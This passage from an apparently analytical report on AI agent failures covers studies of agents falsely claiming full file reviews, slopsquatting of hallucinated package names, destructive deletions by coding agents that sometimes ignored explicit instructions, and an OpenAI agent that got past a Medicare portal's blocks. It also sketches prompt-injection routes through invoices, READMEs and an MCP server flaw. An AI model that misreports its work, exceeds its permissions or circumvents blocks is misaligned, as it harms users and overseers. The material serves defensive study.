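*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether to ship a payments service. The agents could have done the work, because all the files fitted in each model's context and the researchers didn't break any tools or hide any inputs. The researchers compared the agents' reports with records of which files the agents had opened. They used a lenient standard,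 counting a file as covered if a single line found only in that file had entered the context.

Even so, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in the remaining fifth. These are the results for six of the models:

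| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Of those, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three jobs that involved code. Grok seldom made an outright false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so its report would still mislead readers. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete work.

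The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs, and they made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all agent work that is incomplete. These limits do less to explain the finding about honesty, because an agent that had skipped files could still have admitted it.

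In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found the same problem in tasks that change data. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, a script can check the database to see whether the agent did what it claimed. Agents that explicitly signal when they are finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Often the agent had read data without changing anything. Easier tasks had more false successes, because agents searched briefly and then declared the job done.

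Advani also found that models are poor judges of success because they treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. This is a problem for developers who use a second model to check the first. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can also pass on claims from subagents, the helpers it assigns parts of a job, without verifying them. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, more runs covered every file, but the agents still reported half of the incomplete reviews as complete.

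These claims may not be hallucinations in the ordinary sense. Smyth and colleagues treat overclaiming as a separate failure because the agent's context already contains the record that contradicts the claim. They suggest that training may reward a convincing report whether or not the agent did the work. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that doing the work and claiming to have done it always coincided, so the model never learned the difference. This experiment did not test either explanation. OpenAI has tried to correct the incentive by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

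The cause makes little difference to whoever acts on the report. In either case, a script that compares the list of files with the files the agent opened would reveal the discrepancy.

### When an attacker registers the made-up name

A made-up object is usually harmless because the computer can't find it. Package hallucination is an exception because an attacker can publish a package under the made-up name.

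When a program needs a library, a coding agent typically runs a command to download it by name from a public registry such as PyPI or npm. If the model made up the name, the registry normally returns an error. But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask popular models many coding questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and publish malicious code under one of those names. The next time an agent makes up that name, the download succeeds and the attacker's code can run with the agent's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to contact the user or plant text where the agent will read it.

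This is called slopsquatting. The reference list of *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

*We have a package for you!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist. The study used 16 models from 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named in code from commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 made-up names in all.

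*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on five frontier models from 2026. Their hallucination rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. This is a surprisingly small gain given how much models have improved at programming in that time.

All five models also invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. This overlap is more useful to an attacker than a high error rate, because a name that one model invents only once is worthless to them. A malicious package registered under a name that several models invent repeatedly could reach users of any of those models.

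These rates depend on how researchers count. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it, but the study's first three versions treated the two names as the same. They also checked names against registry lists from 2025, so a newer package would appear not to exist.

Checking that a package exists before installing it protects against a hallucinated name only until somebody registers that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names they hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages holding the name or as lookalikes of real ones, so an existence check would have passed them. The researchers' detector adds a second layer of checks. With retries and a backup model, it produced clean code for 76% of 300 prompts. Hallucinations were rare on routine tasks and rose as the prompts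 became more adversarial, so an average rate probably overstates the risk in everyday programming.

There is much less evidence of real attacks than evidence that they would work. The packages on PyPI show that somebody has registered those names, but not that anyone chose them because models make them up, that the code is malicious, or that an agent has installed it. Some of the owners may be researchers, or people who gave an unrelated project a generic name.

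A slopsquatted package could also carry a prompt injection in its documentation, which an agent has good reason to read after installing an unfamiliar library. In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, the researchers had to give the agents the folder with the planted README, whereas an agent that installed a hallucinated package would fetch the hostile text itself.

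## What damage have agents done with no attacker involved?

The Gemini CLI file loss is one of many reports of an agent destroying its own user's work without any attacker. The largest published count of such cases appears to be *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and judged that 344 involved agents causing damage in a business setting. In 188 of those, an autonomous system harmed an organisation directly, with no outside attacker.

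### What Cyera counted

The reports came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, safety research, the security press and forum threads where engineers discuss failures. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They don't say how often the review changed the model's answer.

Their largest group contains 137 cases of actual damage:

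| Kind of damage | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 65 | Dropped databases, wiped files, lost cloud resources |
| Disruption | 30 | Cloud outages, robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers |
| Silent corruption | 23 | Made-up records, false test results |
| Financial loss | 19 | Runaway charges, trading losses |

Another 59 cases involve weak access controls or agents that got around them, and 22 involve exposed data. The totals are rough, because the counts add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and one passage lists 18 data exposures instead of 22.

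The definition is also broad. In one of the data exposures, customer records from Sears Home Services were in a database that anyone could reach, which sounds like an ordinary configuration error in a system that happened to include a chatbot. In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly his whole available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency tied to the dollar), into a different trading account. Halamish and Tokarev classify this under access control, although their damage group is supposed to include unauthorised actions in a user's name. They cite only the user's own bug report as evidence.

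Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product called Agent Guardian. It also sells data-loss-prevention controls, which it recommends applying to agents. In another version of *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera acknowledges that the collection leans towards incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported". Silent corruption is easy to miss, so it could be much more common than 23 cases suggest.

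Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies adopting coding agents. More people were probably also looking for such stories by then. Nobody has a matching count of the tasks that agents completed safely, so the rise doesn't show whether agents were failing more often per task.

Few other counts can be compared with this one, partly because security researchers usually assume an attacker is involved. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* points out that all seven failure modes in the 2026 update of Microsoft's taxonomy for agents involve an attacker.

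Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey in which the security company Trellix asked 600 chief information security officers about insider incidents, meaning harm by people or systems that a company trusts. At companies that had such incidents, the officers attributed an average of 43% to careless or accidental acts by people, 29% to deliberate abuse by people, and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. The 28% figure doesn't separate agents that made mistakes from agents that somebody hijacked.

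### Poor decisions at Replit and Amazon

Incident counts can't show why an agent did the damage. It may have acted on something it made up, misread its instructions, made an error in a command, or made a bad choice despite having the facts right. Knowing the cause would help a company prevent a repeat, since clearer instructions won't fix a faulty command.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with Replit's coding agent. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site, the project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code, and Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to make changes. The agent concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix and wiped the live database, destroying more than 1,200 records.

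The deletion looks like a poor decision, because the agent's reason for it didn't depend on a made-up fact. But the agent may have lost the freeze instruction. Programs that run agents often shorten or drop older text when a session gets long, and a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. An investigator would need the context from just before the deletion to tell which happened. The agent's later statement that it couldn't restore the database is more likely to be a hallucination. It was false, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

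In the second case, in mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS used Amazon's coding agent Kiro on a problem in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times later reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate" the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had operator-level permissions and no second person had to review its changes.

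Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said somebody had set up a role (a set of permissions) wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the event affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

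Both accounts can be true. The wrongly configured role explains why the system allowed the deletion, while the Financial Times's sources described why Kiro tried it. Amazon's statement doesn't address Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it too, but an engineer fixing a minor bug would be unlikely to try.

The evidence for a poor decision is still second-hand. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The sources also described a second outage, which Amazon says never happened. Halamish and Tokarev report both outages without mentioning Amazon's denial.

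### A production database in the wrong place

In July 2026 a developer on Reddit described how Claude Opus 5 had destroyed his website's database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to run a command that compares two versions of that structure.

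For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from a folder of saved changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that and began rebuilding it from an out-of-date folder. This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the folder had no record of them. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

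According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live database with a test one, which would be a hallucination about the state of the system. But the agent may have correctly identified the database as live and had no knowledge that Prisma empties any database it is given as a shadow. Zhang and colleagues count that kind of ignorance about a tool as an ordinary mistake. The agent could also have entered this address in place of the one it intended. All three explanations would produce the same command, and the published account, which rests on one Reddit user, isn't enough to determine which is correct.

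### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, another Reddit user asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it began by clearing out the old copy.

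The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations on the disk. These pointed to the developer's live files. A safe cleanup removes junctions without touching their targets, but this one followed them and deleted the files it found there. It removed roughly 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

The instruction to leave the originals alone was clear, and nothing suggests the agent decided to ignore it. TechRadar's explanation is that the agent didn't recognise the junctions as pointers. The agent may have had a false belief about the folders, or it may never have checked. A programming slip in the cleanup command could have had the same effect. The command would probably show which of these happened, but the developer has since deleted his post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands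 on your machine’*.

### William Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident". It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*.

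The task needed no deletions. A misread instruction seems unlikely, since Baude says he never asked the agent to reorganise anything. The other possible causes are a hallucination, a slip or a poor decision. One guess is that the agent made temporary copies and then gave the wrong folder when deleting them. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that neither the reason for the deletion nor the version of Claude is known.

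### Why an apology is weak evidence

When Baude replied "WTF!!!!", the agent answered that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". The agent that emptied the website's database also said it was at fault. Both agents told their owners what was gone, and Baude's did so before he had noticed anything. That makes such messages useful as damage reports, and better than the false claims of success that Smyth and colleagues found.

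They are much less useful for finding the cause. A model writes an explanation from its context, which may include reasoning it wrote beforehand, but not the internal computation that selected the command. If the reason isn't in the context, the model can still produce a plausible one.

The question also influences the answer. A model trained on human conversation will probably apologize to someone who writes angrily after just losing a year of notes. A person might naturally say "carelessness" here, but the word doesn't identify a wrong path, a false belief or a faulty line of code.

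A more detailed confession gives an investigator something to check. After an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, the founder questioned the agent. It replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a test environment and hadn't read the provider's documentation. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes the reply. A log of tool calls could confirm that the agent never opened the documentation, but not that it guessed.

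An investigator with the full context could also rerun the model from the moment before the deletion, as Zhang and colleagues did with their snapshots. In the Prisma case, the investigator could tell the model in one set of runs that the database is live, and in another that Prisma empties the shadow database. If only one of these statements stopped the model from issuing the command, that would be decent evidence of what it had got wrong. Owners who post a screenshot of an apology usually haven't published enough context for this.

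### The Swedish television case

Sometimes it isn't clear that an agent was responsible. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes were gone. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the episodes.

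The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed. A spokesperson first blamed a technical fault, and the channel said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" agent was involved and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found the "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's own news department had meanwhile repeated the claim about an agent, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

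"Human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the files by hand, or that an employee gave an agent too much access or told it to delete the wrong folder. Lindqvist's earlier wording fits either reading, and Amazon's "user error" is similarly ambiguous. A company that has lost months of work may prefer to blame a person rather than a tool it chose, and an anonymous source may prefer the more exciting story. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes, so outsiders can't check either version.

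The story still circulates as an AI failure. Tom's Hardware, in its November article on Baude, listed the season among deletions by other agents, using the word "reportedly" but omitting TV4's denial. A later count based on press reports could easily include it.

### Permission, confirmation and backups

What made the damage possible is clearer than what caused it. In each of the other five cases, the agent had permission to delete far more than its task required. Baude's agent only needed to edit some notes, and the agent with the junctions only needed to delete files inside the test copy.

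As far as the accounts show, nothing outside the model required anyone to confirm the particular deletion either. Lemkin's eleven instructions were only text in the agent's context. TechRadar describes a similar experience in February 2026, when Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her own Gmail account. She told it to stop deleting and archiving her email, and it carried on. Cyera estimates that requiring explicit approval for irreversible actions would cover most of its 65 deletions. That assumes that the person approving would spot the problem, and the developer with the junctions was expecting a cleanup of several thousand files. (A later section examines approval prompts.)

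Backups made the largest difference to the outcome:

| Case | What was lost | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | More than 1,200 database records | Restoration worked |
| Kiro | Cost Explorer in one region | The interruption lasted 13 hours |
| Opus 5 and Prisma | The contents of 22 tables | Backups and other copies restored part of the data |
| Junctions | 48,218 files | The project had no remote backup |
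| Baude | A syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox restored everything |
| *The Challenge* | A finished season | The backup failed, but the original footage survived |

The developer with the junctions had a local history of his project in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the same cleanup destroyed the stored versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't recover their contents. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, Claude Code's undo feature reverses changes made with the agent's editing tools but not deletions made through shell commands, so it wouldn't have helped. Deleting the files on Baude's computer didn't erase the earlier versions in Dropbox's cloud storage. Mastiff will have to edit its season again from the original footage, and Aftonbladet's source expects the work to take several hundred people.

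## Why do older systems make both risks worse?

In the cases of accidental damage, agents had permission to do far more than their tasks required, and how much was lost depended largely on backups. Both permissions and backups belong to the system an agent controls, not to the model. Legacy systems often have loose permissions and poor backups, so the same bad action by the same agent can do much more damage there.

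### How common legacy systems are

*The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), a report to parliament by the Australian Signals Directorate, found that 59% of Australian government entities said legacy technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures that includes limiting administrators' rights and keeping regular backups. The entities assessed themselves, and the figure is a share of entities rather than systems, so an entity with one troublesome old program counts the same as one that runs almost entirely on old software.

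The share had been 52% in 2023 and 71% in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change*. ASD tightened the Essential Eight in November 2023, so part of the rise may come from harder requirements rather than older computers. Entities most often said they kept legacy technology because they lacked dedicated funding or a viable replacement.

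The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. In police forces and NHS trusts, the share ranges from 10% to 70%. These estimates are rough because most public bodies have no full register of their old systems.

The United States has a list of bad cases instead of a percentage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked the 11 with the highest scores. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) describes these systems, which are 23 to 60 years old and support work such as tax processing, health care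 and the operation of dams. Seven have known security flaws that the agencies can't fix without modernising the system. GAO also says that nobody knows how much legacy technology the federal government has.

### Eight weaknesses

Suppose the invoice agent has to work in an accounting program from the 1990s. Few real systems would have all eight weaknesses below, and some new systems have several. The consequences are inferred from how such software works, not from test results.

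An older program may offer only two kinds of login, one for looking at records and one for doing everything. An agent that enters invoices then needs full access, which also lets it change bank details and delete suppliers, and a planted sentence can direct it to use any of those functions. If the agent hallucinates that two suppliers are duplicates, it can delete one of them. With a login limited to entering invoices, the attempt would have produced an error message.

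The company may connect the agent through a service account that the payroll and stock programs also use. That account must have every permission those programs need, so malicious instructions in an invoice could get the agent to copy salary records. The shared account also makes invented identifiers more dangerous. If the agent makes up a batch number that happens to belong to payroll, the change goes through, whereas it would fail if the account were restricted to invoices. After an incident, the company can't suspend the account without also stopping payroll.

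The password for that account may sit in a script, unchanged for years, because every program that uses it would have to be updated on the same day. An injected agent that can read the script can send the password to the attacker, who can log in directly even after the company has deleted the hostile invoice. A hallucinating agent might mistake the live database for the test copy and log in with the live password from the script. A temporary password that worked only on the test copy would keep the agent out of the live database.

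Old components often trust each other without authentication. For example, an accounting program might write a file of payments to a folder, and at midnight a second program sends the folder's contents to the bank. An injected agent that can write to the folder can make a payment that bypasses the accounting program and its checks. Without any attack, an agent might save a "backup" of yesterday's file in the same folder, and the bank would pay every supplier twice. Eight of GAO's 11 systems can't support "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the organisation's own network. One agency reported that its system doesn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

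Many newer tools can preview what a command would change, and most modern databases can reverse a group of changes until someone confirms them. An older program may do neither and save each entry permanently as soon as the operator presses a key. Without a way to undo changes, the damage lasts whether it came from a prompt injection or a hallucination. The lack of a preview matters mainly for hallucinations, because a message such as "this will delete 4,000 records" could alert the agent to its false belief in time, while an agent following a planted instruction might continue anyway.

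Error messages can fail to prevent bad actions, and unclear ones can also cause them. Suppose a program shows the same code for a missing record, a locked record and a lost connection. If the connection drops after a payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives, an agent that takes the code to mean the payment failed will pay again. An attacker can exploit the same ambiguity by supplying a false explanation, such as a note in an invoice claiming that the code means the supplier's bank details need updating. If the program were well documented, the agent could look up the code. But TechRadar's *Legacy banking systems threaten safe, effective AI adoption*, an opinion piece by the head of a company that sells AI services, describes old banking platforms as often poorly documented and liable to react unpredictably to small changes.

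Logs with little detail make recovery harder. If the program records only an account, a time and a transaction code, investigators can't tell which invoice carried the hostile instruction or which other records the agent changed because of it. An agent that is mistaken but not under attack also can't use such a log to check whether it has already entered an invoice. SiliconANGLE's *Weak API controls are one of the biggest threats* (2026), by the head of security at Postman, an API management vendor, recommends recording the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning steps, the proposed action, any human approval and the outcome. In Australia, 90% of entities had central logging in 2025, according to ASD, but central logging can only collect what each system records.

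The last weakness is hard to see because the safeguard was the person using the software. A clerk who has paid the same plumber for ten years will question an invoice for $80,000, and will notice if the name on the screen doesn't match the name on the paper. Nobody programmed those checks because a clerk was always there to make them. The Postman executive makes a similar point about APIs, which he says "assume the implicit judgment a developer exercises". An agent that replaces the clerk can send the $80,000 after a prompt injection with nothing to stop it, or hallucinate a wrong supplier number, type it in and carry on.

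The UK government has many jobs of this kind. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, but DSIT found that caseworkers then have to re-enter the information into several legacy systems. An agent seems well suited to this work, but it would need an explicit instruction or a programmed check to catch problems that a caseworker may notice while retyping, such as two systems holding different birth dates for the same person.

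### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much these differences could matter. The expected loss is

$$L = N \times p \times a \times u$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the chance that a task leads to a bad action, *a* is the chance that the system accepts that action, and *u* is the loss that remains after recovery. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks, 0.1% of them lead to a bad action, and each bad action puts $100,000 at stake. The agent then attempts ten bad actions, whichever system it is using.

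| System | Bad actions accepted | Unrecovered loss from each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 90%, recovers 95% | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Blocks 20%, recovers 95% | 8 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Blocks 90%, recovers 30% | 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Blocks 20%, recovers 30% | 8 | $70,000 | $560,000 |

The same agent causes 112 times as much loss on the weakest system as on the strongest. To reduce losses by the same factor by improving only the model, the company would need one that attempted a bad action once in 112,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000. Better recovery would save slightly more than better blocking here ($520,000 against $490,000), although this could reverse with other numbers.

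Multiplying averages like this works only if the factors are independent, and an attacker will try to make sure they aren't. A more accurate version adds up the different kinds of bad action, each with its own values:

$$L = N\sum_i p_i\,a_i\,u_i$$

Suppose the strongest system blocks 90% of bad actions because it always refuses deletions, which make up nine in ten, and always accepts changes of bank details, which make up the rest. An attacker who learns this will ask only for changes of bank details. The system then blocks none of them, and the expected loss rises from $5,000 to $50,000. If the payments leave the company before anyone notices, and the bank can't get them back, the loss is the full $1 million, which is more than the weakest system loses in the table.

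A system's record of stopping accidents is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks. Hallucinations aren't aimed at gaps in the checks, so averages describe them better than they describe attacks, but the factors can still be linked. An ambiguous error message that makes an agent guess raises *p*, the chance of a bad action, so *p* depends on the system as well as the model.

### The Medicare portal

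In September 2026, Australians began arguing publicly about how far to blame old technology after the government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this website to look up aggregated figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another agency and turned to the Medicare site.

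OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the site, that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around the site's blocks, which were telling it "no". This resembles Microsoft's example of a coding agent that changes a production server it should leave alone. The published accounts don't allege that anyone planted text for the agent or that it acted on something it had made up, but the case is still relevant to old systems because a server that takes commands from anyone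 on the internet would also take them from a hijacked or mistaken agent.

The government put most of the blame on OpenAI, with good reason, since the company didn't report the breach until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. By November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory safety standards and a new regulator for AI developers, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the official statement gave no deadlines or penalties and didn't define an out-of-control model.

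But the government also described the portal as a dated legacy system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to move to a newer and better-protected platform. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) asked how ready government systems were for more capable agents and who was responsible for securing them. Abu Barkat ullah answered in Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026) that the matter is "more complicated than simply blaming the legacy systems". He thinks AI doesn't create the flaws in ageing systems but may change how quickly and persistently somebody finds and uses them. He wants governments to find and retire exposed systems, and developers to control their agents.

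Barkat ullah's view fits the case best. In the formula, OpenAI's safeguards affect the chance that its agent attempts a break-in, and the portal's design affects the chance that the attempt works. Services Australia hadn't connected this agent to anything, so it couldn't control the agent's behaviour and could only have improved the portal.

The public accounts don't establish that the portal's age caused the flaw, and a careless developer could write a new website that runs commands from strangers. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". One likely reason is that the portal, though easy to enter, was separate from the main Medicare system and held aggregated statistics of little value.

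Services Australia began investigating only after it read OpenAI's email on 11 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. It is unclear from the timeline whether the portal's logs had too little detail to show the intrusion or whether nobody was looking at them.

### Is age the cause?

The claim that legacy systems are less secure is partly true by definition if "legacy" means unable to meet current security requirements, whatever a system's age. It is more useful to ask whether age itself makes a system weak, or whether an organisation would do better to look for weaknesses directly.

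GAO's list gives some reason to doubt that age is the cause. Of the 11 systems, the six with full vendor support average about 49 years old, while the four with some unsupported hardware or software average about 34. The Commerce Department couldn't give complete information for the remaining one. A 51-year-old tax system has no hardware older than six months, but the youngest system on the list, which helps run dams and power plants, is 23 years old and has no vendor support.

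This doesn't mean that older systems are better supported in general. GAO awarded points for both age and lack of support, so a younger system usually needed some other serious problem to get onto the list. The age of the hardware is more informative. Somebody has kept paying to maintain the supported systems, and in those that have their own hardware, the oldest is at most three years old, compared with 13 to 23 years in the four unsupported systems.

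The Australian survey also shows that organisations can have weak controls without blaming old technology. In 2025, 78% of entities missed the required level on at least one of the eight measures, but only 59% reported that legacy technology had affected their efforts, so at least 19% fell short without reporting that obstacle. 46% met the standard for restricting administrators' privileges, and 34% met it for multi-factor authentication. These figures cover each entity as a whole, including its new systems.

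Some old systems may be safer for an agent to use than new ones. A mainframe can check each user's right to each file, and a bank that has maintained those rules for decades may give an agent less freedom than a start-up gives it over a new cloud database. The damage at Replit and Amazon happened on modern infrastructure, where people had given agents broad permissions.

Obscurity may help against attackers, since someone who has never seen a company's accounting program won't know which codes to put in a planted instruction. But it is a weak defence if the attacker can get the agent to explore the program first. It is also likely to make hallucinations worse, because a model trained on little text about a program has to guess more.

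Isolation is a better protection. One agency in GAO's review has a system with parts that can't receive software updates, and it keeps that system disconnected from its own network and the internet. Connecting the system to an agent that also reads email or web pages would remove this protection, even if the old code stayed the same.

New software can have serious flaws too. In October 2026, several Australian government websites went offline after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of them, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Running a recent version was no protection until the patches came out, and systems that nobody can update stay exposed even after that.

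Even that advantage may be shrinking. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. He is a politician arguing for new laws, and Head Topics gives no source for his numbers. If they are roughly right, a modern system that is patched once a month would be exposed for most of that month, much like a legacy one.

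Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This is a fair description of shared accounts and old passwords, which human attackers could misuse long before there were agents. It fits the clerk's judgement less well. The accounting program and the clerk together may have formed a reasonably safe system for thirty years, and the company creates the gap on the day it replaces the clerk. (The next section looks at what has happened when companies connected agents to older interfaces.)

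None of the three official reviews isolates the effect of a system's age. ASD asked organisations whether legacy technology had hindered them, DSIT estimated how much legacy technology there is, and GAO used age as one criterion for choosing which systems to review. The injection tests described earlier compared models, attacks and defences, but did not compare old systems with new ones.

An experiment could separate the effect of a system's age from the weaknesses that often come with it. Researchers could put an older system's accounting database behind a modern interface and give an agent a set of invoices, some with planted instructions and some too faint to read. They could then add the weaknesses one at a time, such as a single shared login or a vague error code, and repeat the test with the same agent and invoices. Each time, they would measure how many bad actions the system accepted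 and how much of the damage they could undo. If the shared login caused most of the damage, a company could fix that without replacing the old program.

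## What has happened when agents were connected to older interfaces?

Loose permissions and missing undo functions have already appeared in several published flaws and at least one real deletion. In the best-documented cases, a safeguard existed, but in a different part of the system from the one the agent used. The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of connection than for others.

| Connection | Evidence so far |
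|---|---|
| Databases | Published flaws and researchers' tests, with no named victim |
| Programming interfaces | One real deletion, and one serious flaw that a researcher demonstrated |
| Desktop programs without an API | General tests of computer-use agents, and inference about old programs |
| Network equipment | A simulation with three small models |
| Industrial controllers | Inference from how the protocols work |

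### Databases

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about its customers, whose records are in a PostgreSQL database. The company installs an MCP server and gives it the database's address and one login. When an employee asks a question, the model writes an SQL query and puts it in a tool call. The MCP server sends the query to the database under its own login and returns the results to the model, so every query comes from the same database user, whichever employee asked the question.

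Anthropic published an example of such a server in November 2024 and said it could only read data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why this was wrong. The server ran each query in a read-only transaction, a group of operations in which Postgres refuses to change anything. But it accepted several SQL statements at once, so a query could end the read-only transaction and then make any change the database login allowed.

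Datadog recommends using a login without write permission, which would have blocked those changes. A smaller problem would remain because the server reused its connections. An attacker could change a setting on one, such as the query time limit, and make other people's queries fail.

A researcher reported the flaw privately eight days after the server's release. Anthropic corrected the server's source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the packages people downloaded stayed unpatched. The server had become legacy software within eight months of its release, yet developers were still downloading about 21,000 copies a week from npm when Datadog published its findings in August.

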